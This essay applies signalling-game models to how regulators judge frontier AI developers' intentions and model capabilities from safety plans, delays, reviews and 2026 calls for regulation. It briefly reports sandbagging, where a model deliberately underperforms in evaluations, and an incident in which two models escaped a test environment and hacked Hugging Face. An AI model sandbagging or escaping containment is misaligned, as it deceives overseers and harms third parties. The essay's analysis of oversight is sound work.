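# How regulators can infer a frontier AI developer's intentions and capabilities from its behaviour

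## The regulator's problem as a signalling game

A signalling game is a model of two parties, one of whom knows something the other wants to know. The informed party acts first. The other observes the action, infers what it can, and chooses a response that affects them both. Economists developed these models in the 1970s and 1980s to explain hiring, insurance and the sale of used cars.

The same structure applies when a government regulates frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The regulator, meaning any public body with the power to impose oversight on such a company, cannot see whether the company's leaders are careful or reckless, or how dangerous its newest model is. It sees the company's statements, promises, test results, release dates and occasional breaches. The company chooses most of these knowing that the regulator is watching.

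*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) treats AI developers as senders of signals and regulators as one of several audiences. It argues that anything a company visibly does or doesn't do can be a signal, whether or not the company meant to communicate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI companies' incentives may diverge from those of the state that hosts them, so the regulator can't assume that a company wants it to know the truth. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator also has to prove non-compliance, so anything a company keeps private about its data, model weights and training makes it easier for the company to evade the rules.

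### The order of play

The standard game, as Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, describe it, has one sender and one receiver. With a developer and a regulator in those roles, it runs like this:

1. The developer learns its type, which is whatever it knows about itself and the regulator does not. The regulator starts with a probability for each type, the prior, and both sides know what the prior is.
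2. The developer acts. Anything it says or does that the regulator observes, and that may depend on its type, is a signal.
3. The regulator observes the signal and revises its belief, the probability it now gives to each type.
4. The regulator either imposes strict oversight or leaves the developer alone, and the game ends.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) distinguishes signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, which it cannot. A worker's education is a signal, and a worker's age is an index. A developer's safety policy is a signal. The developer's past breaches of that policy are an index because it can no longer change them, although they were choices at the time.

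### The running example

Suppose a developer is either careful or reckless, and the regulator assigns each type a prior probability of 0.5. Without strict oversight, a reckless developer causes expected harm of 10 and a careful one causes none. Strict oversight prevents the harm but lowers the regulator's payoff by 4, whichever type it faces. Freedom from oversight is worth 6 to either type.

| | Regulator leaves it alone | Regulator oversees it |
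|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | regulator 0, developer 6 | regulator −4, developer 0 |
| Reckless developer | regulator −10, developer 6 | regulator −4, developer 0 |

The regulator believes with probability *b* that the developer is careful. Its expected loss is 10 × (1 − *b*) if it leaves the developer alone, and its loss is 4 if it oversees the developer. Leaving the developer alone is therefore no worse than oversight when *b* is at least 0.6. At the prior of 0.5, the expected loss from leaving the developer alone is 5, so a regulator that learns nothing will oversee everyone. Careful and reckless developers therefore have the same reason to convince the regulator that they are careful.

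The numbers are assumptions, and they determine the threshold, which equals one minus the ratio of oversight cost to harm. If the harm were 100, the regulator would need a belief of 0.96 before it chose to forgo oversight. The threshold also depends on the assumption that oversight works perfectly. If oversight prevented only four fifths of the harm, the threshold would drop to 0.5 and the regulator would have no clear default.

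### Intentions and capabilities

In the example, the regulator is unsure only about the developer's intentions. The harm figure is set as if the regulator already knew what the model can do. In practice the regulator knows neither, and the developer has different incentives to mislead it about each. A reckless developer wants to look careful, while a developer with a dangerous model, even one with decent intentions, may want the model to look weaker than it is, because a weak model attracts less oversight.

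Regulators cannot observe a developer's intentions directly. Rosenstock illustrates this with two companies that publish the same ethical commitments, where one means them and the other is saying what customers and regulators want to hear. The people who drafted the commitments may be sincere at both companies, but the company as a whole may still act otherwise. Evidence about intentions therefore has to come from conduct that a reckless developer would find harder or more expensive to copy.

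A capability is a property of a model, so a regulator can at least test for it. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it, but a failure may mean either that the model is incapable or that the tester didn't try very hard, and a developer that wants to look weak has no reason to try hard. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* adds a statistical problem: without direct access to the model, a regulator can judge compliance only from its behaviour on a finite set of test cases.

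Evidence about capabilities also changes how much evidence about intentions the regulator needs. If tests showed that the model could do twice the damage, the harm figure would rise from 10 to 20 and the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

### From an observation to a belief

The regulator revises its belief by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of careful to reckless after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

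The likelihood ratio is the probability that a careful developer would send this signal, divided by the probability that a reckless one would. At a ratio of 1, the regulator learns nothing. In the running example, the odds that the developer is careful start at 1 to 1, and the regulator changes its mind only if its belief reaches 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The signal must therefore be at least 1.5 times as likely from a careful developer as from a reckless one.

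Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that 90% of careful developers and 60% of reckless ones would publish a detailed safety plan. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a published plan raises the regulator's probability that the developer is careful from 0.5 to only 0.6. If 80% of reckless developers would publish one, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the probability rises to only 0.53. How responsible the plan sounds matters only to the extent that reckless developers find a responsible-sounding plan harder to produce. A missing plan would be much stronger evidence than a published one. In the first case, 10% of careful developers and 40% of reckless ones would publish nothing, so a missing plan would lower the probability to 0.2.

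The same arithmetic shows why the effort behind a capability test matters. Suppose a thorough test detects a dangerous ability in 70% of the models that have it and never gives a false positive. A clean result then has a ratio of 1 to 0.3 in favour of "harmless", and a regulator that began at even odds raises its probability that the model is harmless to 0.77. If the developer runs a half-hearted test that would catch only 20%, a clean result raises that probability to only 0.56.

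### What each type chooses to do

The percentages for the safety plan were assumed. In the game, the developer chooses them based on how it expects the regulator to respond, and the regulator's response depends on what it thinks each type of developer would choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices and beliefs in which these expectations are consistent. *Signaling Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives three conditions for the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual version for signalling games. Each type of sender does what is best for it, given how the receiver will respond. After any signal that some type sends, the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and responds as well as it can. After a signal that no type sends, the receiver's response must still be the best one under some belief, but the definition doesn't specify which.

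Spence gave the original example. An employer cannot tell which workers have a productivity of 1 and which have a productivity of 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half, and in the model it teaches them nothing. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth getting, so the employer judges every worker's productivity correctly. The employer can learn from education here only because it costs the less productive workers more.

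A developer's counterpart to education might be an outside safety review that it pays for and publishes. Suppose the review costs a careful developer 2 and a reckless one 7, because the reckless one has to fix far more before it can pass. Either type would gain 6 by passing, so only the careful developer pays for the review. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types behave differently and the regulator can infer the type from the behaviour. The regulator now spends 4 on oversight only when the developer is reckless, so its average loss falls from 4 to 2. That saving of 2 is the most it should pay for any evidence about the developer's type.

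In a pooling equilibrium all types behave alike and the regulator is left with its prior. Spence found that workers can pool on no education or on a modest amount of it. In the second case, everyone studies because the employer would assume that anyone who did not was less productive, and the requirement persists although it does not separate workers by productivity. The same could happen with safety practices. With a prior of 0.7, a regulator would be willing to leave alone every developer that had paid for a review, and if the review cost each type less than 6, both types might buy one to avoid suspicion. This cannot happen at the running example's prior of 0.5, because a regulator that learned nothing from the review would oversee everyone, so no developer would pay for it.

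Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, treats separating and pooling as two extremes with partly revealing outcomes between them. These are semi-separating equilibria, in which one type imitates the other some of the time. Suppose the review costs a careful developer 2, as before, but a reckless one only 3. Full separation is now impossible, since a reckless developer would gladly pay 3 to gain 6. There is an equilibrium, however, in which every careful developer buys the review and two thirds of reckless developers do. The likelihood ratio of a review is then 1 to 2/3, or 1.5, which brings the regulator to exactly 0.6, where it does not mind which way it decides. It leaves half of the reviewed developers alone. Half a chance of gaining 6 is worth 3, the price of the review to a reckless developer, so reckless developers do not mind whether they copy or not. (Nobody has to picture a company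 tossing a coin. The two thirds can equally be the share of reckless developers that imitate.)

In this last case, the regulator learns that a developer with no review is certainly reckless and that one with a review is somewhat more likely to be careful than before. But the regulator's average loss is still 4, the same as if it had overseen everyone from the start, because reckless developers imitate careful ones just often enough to make the information worthless to it. The careful developer is the one that gains, since it gives up 2 for an even chance of 6.

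How much a real regulator can trust such calculations depends on how it formed its beliefs. In Spence's model, the employer hires successive groups of workers, sees how they perform, and corrects its mistakes. Spence also assumed that signallers were numerous and entered the market too rarely to build reputations. Frontier AI developers are few and deal with the same regulator repeatedly. If the harms in question are also rare, the regulator could hold a wrong belief for a long time before anything contradicted it.

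### Moves that nobody expected

If no developer has ever bought the earlier review, which costs 2 and 7, Bayes' rule can't determine what the regulator should believe when one first does, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The regulator might decide that a company that pays for a review must have something to hide, and oversee it. A careful developer that foresaw this wouldn't buy one. Nobody would buy a review, so the regulator would never see evidence against its odd belief, and it would keep losing 4 on every developer when it could be losing 2.

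Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, trace the large number of equilibria in these games to the receiver's freedom to believe almost anything after a message it did not expect. Kreps and Sobel describe a receiver in this position as one who "threatens with beliefs". Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out threats that the receiver would not want to carry out under any belief, but it allows threats that rest on pessimistic beliefs.

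Cho and Kreps's best-known remedy is the intuitive criterion. Under this criterion, a receiver who sees a surprising move should give weight only to the types that could do better by making it than they are doing already, if the receiver responded as favourably as it reasonably could. Wolitzky presents this as a speech the sender might make along with the move, explaining that only certain types would have any reason to make it. A reckless developer could never gain from a review that cost it 7, because the best possible response is worth 6. The regulator should therefore conclude that a developer that buys the review is careful, and leave it alone. Careful developers can work this out too, so they buy the review, and the criterion rules out the equilibrium in which nobody does.

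If the review lowers a reckless developer's payoff by 3, the argument no longer works, because either type might gain from choosing it. A stricter test, which Sobel lists as condition D1, attributes an unexpected move to the type with the most to gain from it. A careful developer would choose the review if its chance of then being left alone were better than one in three, and a reckless one only if the chance were better than one in two. Under D1, the regulator therefore attributes an unexpected review to the careful type, which rules out this equilibrium as well.

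These tests compare every unexpected move with what each type gets in the existing equilibrium. Kreps and Sobel report the objection that nobody can take those payoffs for granted if the equilibrium is itself in doubt. Wolitzky reports another objection, which he calls the Stiglitz critique, that if senders can make such speeches, the model should include them.

He also presents an alternative, due to Denti (2021), in which the receiver has to pay to observe the signal. This seems closer to how regulators work. If every developer is sure to have bought the review, the regulator has no reason to spend money on checking, and once it stops checking, developers who don't value the review for its own sake have no reason to keep buying it. If no developer values it that way, universal purchase can't last. In Denti's game, when the cost of observing is low enough to be worth paying, the weaker type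 fails to send the signal just often enough to give the receiver a reason to keep checking.

### Where two types and one regulator fall short

Real developers come in more than two types. A third type might mean well but be careless, and adding it weakens the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky shows that in Spence's game the criterion selects the least-cost separating equilibrium with two types but not with three or more. To rule out the reckless type, a precaution must be so costly that a reckless developer would not take it even to pass for the most careful type. The careless developer, in the middle, can count only on the regulator seeing it as it is or as somewhat better, which may not be worth the cost. Condition D1 still selects the least-cost separating equilibrium in that game with any number of types.

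The example also has a single regulator, whose response the developer can predict. An actual developer may not know whether the regulator would punish a breach, and it usually answers to more than one authority. A second regulator for which oversight cost 2 instead of 4 would need a belief of 0.8, and evidence that satisfied the first would not satisfy it. Rosenstock also observes that the same public signal can mean different things to different receivers. A company that wants its regulator to think its model is weak probably wants its investors to think it is strong, and a press release reaches both. The likelihood ratio of a boast or a modest disclaimer therefore depends on which audience the company mainly had in mind.

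The standard signalling game assumes that a player's type stays fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which applies signalling models to states that fear one another's AI programmes, points out that this assumption fails when the decision-makers change or change their minds, and companies replace their executives more easily than states replace their governments.

The first step of the game, in which the developer learns its type, may be the assumption that fits AI worst. A developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, but it also relies on tests, which can miss things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one reason, known as sandbagging: a model may deliberately underperform during evaluation and so appear less dangerous than it is. The developer may then be deceived too. Even a perfect separating equilibrium reveals only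 what the developer believes. If its own tests leave it 70% confident that a model is harmless, a completely honest signal can make the regulator only 70% confident. Where a dangerous model left alone would do harm of 100 and oversight still costs 4, the regulator needs to be 96% confident that the model is harmless before forgoing oversight, and no signal from this developer could justify that confidence.

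## What statements that cost nothing can reveal

Suppose a developer announces that it takes safety seriously. This is cheap talk, meaning that the developer loses nothing by saying it, even if it proves false. In the running example, careful and reckless developers gain equally from being left alone, so both would make the announcement if it made that any more likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the regulator's belief stays at 0.5 and the regulator oversees everyone, as it would have without the announcement.

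Habit or conscience might keep some reckless developers from making the announcement at first. But if their silence made it persuasive enough that the regulator left announcers alone, the silent developers would see that they could gain up to 6 by making it, and they would start to do so.

In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) calls this outcome a babbling equilibrium. It is the cheap-talk version of pooling, and every cheap-talk game has one. Other equilibria can exist even when every type of sender wants the same thing, but in those the sender must be indifferent between all the messages it uses. So in the running example, no statement can persuade the regulator to leave anyone alone.

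All of this assumes that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie, at the other. A law that punished false safety statements would move developers some way towards verifiable disclosure.

### When interests partly coincide

Neither type of developer in the running example ever wants oversight. A developer that would itself suffer from a serious accident probably wants some, though less than the regulator does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much statements alone can reveal when the two sides' interests partly overlap.

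Suppose the danger of a new model is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number. The regulator chooses how strictly to respond, on the same scale, and wants its response to equal the danger. The developer wants the response to be lower than the danger by a fixed amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the developer wants a response of 0.4. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response it wants and the actual one.

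Exact honesty can't last here. If the regulator believed every reported figure, a developer with a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the developer would start reporting 0.3, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender, here the developer, in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

With two ranges, "low" and "high", the cut between them, *c*, follows from what the developer at the boundary wants:

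1. After "low", the danger lies between 0 and *c*, so the regulator's best response is the average, *c*/2.
2. After "high", the danger lies between *c* and 1, so the best response is (1 + *c*)/2.
3. A developer whose danger is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise developers just to one side of the cut would switch. It wants a response of *c* − *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses: *c* − *b* = 1/4 + *c*/2.
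4. Solving for the cut gives *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*.

At *b* = 0.1 the cut is at 0.7, and the regulator responds with 0.35 to "low" and 0.85 to "high". A developer at the cut wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses. The cut rises with *b* and reaches 1 at *b* = 0.25. From there on, no developer would say "high", and the regulator learns nothing from what developers say. Three ranges would require *b* to be below 1/12, or about 0.083, so at *b* = 0.1 there can be at most two.

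Even two crude messages help both sides considerably. The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 without communication to 0.031 with it, and the developer's loss falls by the same amount. The regulator can estimate the danger more precisely from an admission of danger than from a reassurance, because "high" covers only 0.7 to 1, while "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.7.

Babbling is still an equilibrium at *b* = 0.1, but Wolitzky reports an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for setting it aside. If a developer is known to want leniency, the regulator should believe it when it confesses to the greatest possible danger. A developer whose danger is 1 wants a response of 0.9. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would rather confess and get 1, which is much closer to 0.9. In the equilibrium with two messages it already gets 0.85, which is closer still, so it has no reason to reveal more.

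The result changes if danger comes in steps. Suppose the only possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and *b* is still 0.1. A truthful developer gets a response 0.1 above what it wants, while one that understates the danger by a step gets a response 0.15 below. Complete honesty is now an equilibrium, because even the smallest possible lie moves the response too far. A regulator can't create this situation by offering only four answers on a form. If the danger really varies smoothly, a developer just above the line between two answers will choose the lower one.

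A regulator may be able to trust a developer's comparisons even when it can't trust its absolute claims. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods cares only about making a sale. The seller can still credibly tell the buyer which good is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a regulator that couldn't trust a developer's account of how dangerous its model was might still trust it on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons were the greater worry. This works only if the developer doesn't mind where the regulator looks. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. In the regulator's case, a developer that found biological inspections slightly more annoying would point to cyberattacks whatever the truth.

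### One statement, two audiences

So far the regulator has been the only listener. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, add a second and find that a speaker may be credible in public even when neither listener would believe it in private.

Suppose a developer's model is either strong or weak. Investors will fund the developer if they think the model is strong, but the regulator will oversee the developer if it thinks the same. In private, every developer would tell investors that its model was strong and tell the regulator that it was weak, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so the developer has to choose between seeking funding and avoiding oversight. Let freedom from oversight be worth 6, as before, and let funding be worth 9 to a developer with a strong model but only 3 to one with a weak model, because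 a weak model will soon disappoint investors.

| Public claim, if both audiences believe it | Payoff with a strong model | Payoff with a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is strong": funding and oversight | 9 | 3 |
| "Our model is weak": no funding and no oversight | 6 | 6 |

Each developer now does better by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor.

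If funding were worth 9 to both developers, however, both would boast in public, and the regulator could not tell from their statements which had the strong model. Making a company speak to investors and regulators together helps only if the temptation to boast outweighs the temptation to understate capabilities for companies with strong models, but not for companies with weak models.

A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer might tell a regulator about a security flaw in private, because it wants help fixing it, but deny the flaw in front of investors. Private reporting channels can therefore give regulators information that public statements would not.

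A company may also choose not to speak. If investors assume that a model is strong until they hear otherwise, and the regulator assumes it is weak, a developer that stays vague gets both the funding and the freedom. In the example, staying vague is worth 15 to the developer with the strong model and 9 to the one with the weak model, more than either gets by speaking. A regulator that wants the benefit of mutual discipline may have to require a public statement.

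Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games and found that speakers conveyed more information when a separating equilibrium existed than when the only equilibrium was babbling. Adding a second audience also changed what speakers revealed to the first.

OpenAI's public statements of 2026 are a harder test. In September, Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, which investors like to hear. He also wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create ever more capable successors, "is not happening today", which is more for regulators. Because both claims had to fit into one text, OpenAI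 took a position between what would most please investors and what would most please regulators. That is compatible with mutual discipline, but a company under no discipline could have written the same text. A better test would compare it with what OpenAI tells investors in private.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI also said its Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. A company interested only in avoiding oversight would have kept this to itself. By the logic of the table, the admission is good evidence of capability only if a company with a weaker model would have been worse off for making it.

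Claims about intentions don't become more credible when a company makes them publicly to both regulators and investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that calling for stricter rules could reassure both groups after an embarrassing security incident. A company that wants both to think it careful has no incentive to tell them different things, so having to give them the same message does not keep it honest.

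### The calls for regulation in 2026

The security incident happened in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the hack triggered no disclosure rule. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that SB 53 requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI wanted it to also require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. On 9 September Lehane also called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more Californian bills.

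A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his proposals as outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

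Amodei had changed his position as well. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the US antitrust authorities, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since regulation would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. Fladgate attributes the phrase "moat digging" to him, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes it to the administration and applies it to the request for an exemption. His objection therefore didn't extend to every call for regulation.

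Asking for regulation can be cheap talk, even though oversight costs a developer 6 in the running example. The request costs the developer 6 only if it leads to oversight that would not have happened otherwise. At a prior of 0.5 the regulator oversees everyone anyway, so a reckless developer can ask for oversight as freely as a careful one.

There are at least three ways to read the 2026 requests. The companies may really be worried. They may want to harm competitors: if a rule costs a developer 2 but slows its rivals enough to bring it 3 in extra business, the developer gains by asking for the rule whether it is careful or reckless. (A company might go further and exceed existing rules in the hope that regulators impose the same standard on everyone.) Or the companies may expect rules anyway and want to influence them, or at least to get some credit for asking. All three readings predict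 the same public statements, so a regulator has to look at what a company does when the readings diverge:

| What happens | Real concern | Harm to competitors | Rules expected anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators propose exempting smaller rivals | Company accepts this if the rivals' models pose little danger | Company opposes it | Company has little reason to care |
| The rules become unlikely to pass | Company keeps pushing, and adopts them itself | Company keeps pushing | Company loses interest |
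| A proposed rule would cost the company more than its rivals | Company may still support it | Company opposes it | Company supports it only to avoid something worse |

The exemptions for smaller companies are some evidence against a plan to crush startups. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, and Lehane wants national safety requirements to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". But Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could create a moat, particularly if they later applied to more companies. OpenAI knew of this effect, having warned California's governor in a 2025 letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. An exemption for startups also does not help a medium-sized rival. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes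 Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who described Amodei's plan as another attempt by incumbents to shape regulation.

The timing of OpenAI's support fits the expectation of rules fairly well, at least in California. The four bills it endorsed in September had already passed the legislature. Lehane says the company reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in capabilities, which may be true, but by then OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them and could change little. It was also interested in a single standard before the jump. In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count as compliance with state law.

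The expectation of new rules is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's request for a national law. Fladgate reports that President Trump was dismissing safety warnings as a "hoax" that same month, so OpenAI had little reason to think strict federal law was imminent. But a company risks very little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to get.

The antitrust waiver can also help distinguish the readings. Lehane said he saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If so, worried companies can start now, and a company that refused to do anything until it got a broad exemption would look more like the ones Ferguson described. But agreeing to slow development restrains competition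 far more than sharing safety information does, so requesting a waiver is not suspicious in itself.

Anthropic's conduct that month was harder to reconcile with its chief executive's essay. Fladgate reports that while Amodei was calling for outside evaluators with permanent access, the company decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK government's AI testing institute before release. One refusal may have an innocent explanation. But a company can give evaluators access without waiting for a law or a waiver, so regulators can learn more from whether it does so than from another essay.

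As Kimura points out, the rules could be necessary and also benefit OpenAI, and even a careful company may welcome protection from competitors. Requests for rules are weak evidence on their own that a developer is careful. If 80% of careful developers and 70% of reckless ones would call for stricter rules after a public incident, a regulator who starts with a 50% belief that a developer is careful should raise it to only 53% after such a call. If 40% of careful developers and 20% of reckless ones would still lobby for an expensive rule after the public had lost interest, that lobbying would raise the regulator's belief from 50% to 67%, enough to leave the developer alone.

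Motive also affects how the regulator should interpret a warning. The earlier calculation assumed that developers want a weaker response than the danger warrants, but a developer hoping to burden its rivals wants a stronger one. If it wants the response to be 0.1 higher than warranted, the cut moves from 0.7 to 0.3, and "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The regulator's best response to the same warning then falls from 0.85 to 0.65, and reassurance becomes the more precise of the two messages.

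## Delays, cancelled releases and other costly actions

Holding back a finished model for a few months is expensive, unlike making an announcement, because the model earns nothing in the meantime. But a regulator can't infer from the expense alone whether a developer is careful or reckless. As with education in Spence's model, an action works as a costly signal only if it costs one type more than the other. If the regulator rewarded a safety measure with freedom from oversight worth 6 to either type, and the measure cost each type 5, both would adopt it. If it instead cost a careful developer 0.5 and a reckless one 6.5, only the careful developer would adopt it, so the regulator could distinguish them even though the careful developer had spent little.

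### How long a delay has to be

Suppose a month's delay costs a careful developer 1 unit and a reckless one 3 units. The careful developer might lose less because it had planned to spend part of the month on testing anyway, while the reckless one was ready to start selling. The regulator leaves alone any developer that waits *t* months and oversees the rest.

1. A reckless developer would pay 3*t* to gain 6, so it stops finding the wait worthwhile when *t* reaches 2.
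2. A careful developer would pay *t* to gain 6, so it is willing to wait up to 6 months.
3. Any required delay between 2 and 6 months therefore separates the types. (At exactly 2 months the reckless developer breaks even, and the usual assumption is that it then doesn't bother.)

The careful developer loses less from a two-month delay than from any of the others. It keeps 4 of the 6 it gains, whereas after a five-month delay it would keep only 1 and the regulator would learn nothing more. The intuitive criterion also selects the two-month delay, because only a careful developer could gain from waiting longer.

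A one-month delay works less well for the careful developer than a two-month delay. The shorter delay would reduce a reckless developer's payoff by only 3, the same as the cheaper review described earlier, so some reckless developers would copy it. The careful developer would then have only an even chance of being left alone and would get 2 on average, so it would rather wait the second month and get 4.

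The calculation depends on a property that economists call single crossing. A careful developer will wait an extra month if doing so raises its chance of being left alone by at least one in six, while a reckless developer needs an increase of at least one in two. On a graph with delay on the horizontal axis and that chance on the vertical axis, a line joining the combinations that a careful developer likes equally well is always flatter than the same kind of line for a reckless developer, so the two can cross only once.

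A careful developer does not necessarily lose less by delaying a release than a reckless one does. A developer whose model is unfinished or disappointing loses little by waiting, so a delay may be evidence of a weak product and not of the company's intentions. If the careful developer has the better model, it might lose more by waiting, and a long delay would then be evidence of recklessness.

The regulator also has to know that there was a delay. It sees the release date, but usually has only the developer's word for when the model was ready. A developer could say that a model released in May could have been released in March whether or not that was true, so the claim is weak evidence unless someone outside the company can confirm it.

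### Competition and legal requirements

When rivals are about to release similar models, waiting becomes more expensive for a careful developer, because its customers may not come back. If the reckless developer's cost stays at 3 a month, the range of useful delays shrinks from the top:

| Careful developer's cost per month | Delays that separate the types | What the careful developer keeps after 2 months |
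|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 6 months | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 months | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 to 2.4 months | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 |

If delay costs both types 3 a month, they give up at the same point, so delay no longer distinguishes them. Competition has this effect only if it brings the two costs together. If rivals added 1.5 a month to both, making them 2.5 and 4.5, delays of 1.33 to 2.4 months would still separate the types. Such a gap seems less likely for a product whose main cost of waiting is lost customers, since customers can leave a careful developer as quickly as a reckless one.

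A larger prize causes a different problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state that expects overwhelming power from advanced AI may accept almost any sacrifice now to look restrained until it has that power. If freedom from oversight were worth 60 in the running example, a reckless developer would wait up to 20 months for it and a careful developer up to 60. In theory, a delay of more than 20 months could still distinguish the two, but few companies could go that long without releasing anything.

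Once the law requires an action, regulators can no longer use it to distinguish careful developers from others. If every developer had to wait two months, a two-month wait would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the regulator's belief would stay at 0.5. To set itself apart, a careful developer would have to wait two months longer than the law required. The same would happen under an industry-wide slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed. Careful developers would lose less by waiting, but the regulator could not tell which developers would have waited even if the others had not.

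Such rules can still be worthwhile, since the testing that developers do in the extra time may prevent harm whatever their motives. Rules can also make companies disclose information that none would volunteer. Brundage notes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that proof of good conduct may expose a company's security arrangements or intellectual property. If every company must share such proof, none has to take the commercial risk of going first.

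### Four ways to make a signal costly

Much of the thinking about costly signals in AI policy comes from the study of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show resolve. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Real leaders do sometimes seem to bluff, which Fearon noted as a puzzle.

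In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek observed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek called the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs. The examples below come from *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report that applied all four mechanisms to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example in AI |
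|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

For a regulator, the most important distinction is whether a developer's later conduct affects the cost of the action. If it does, the mechanism can itself make the action cost reckless developers more than careful ones. Suppose a developer deposits 12 and forfeits it if inspectors find that it has been reckless. If inspectors would catch half of the reckless developers and never accuse a careful one, the deposit costs a reckless developer 6 on average and a careful one nothing. Or suppose research into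 how models work costs 7 upfront, and a developer gets 5 back only if it later uses the results to make its models safer. The careful developer then pays 2 and the reckless one 7, the same as for the outside review in the original example.

Sunk and installment costs are the same for careful and careless developers unless something else makes them lower for the careful ones. CSET's examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. Imposing these requirements may show that a government is serious, but it can't show which of the licensed companies are careful.

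Quek describes a further weakness of installment costs. Some are unavoidable once the sender has committed itself, but others last only as long as the sender chooses to bear them. A company that sets up a permanent safety team, for example, can disband it the next year. When the costs are of this second kind, the sender may need to bind itself before anyone believes that it will continue.

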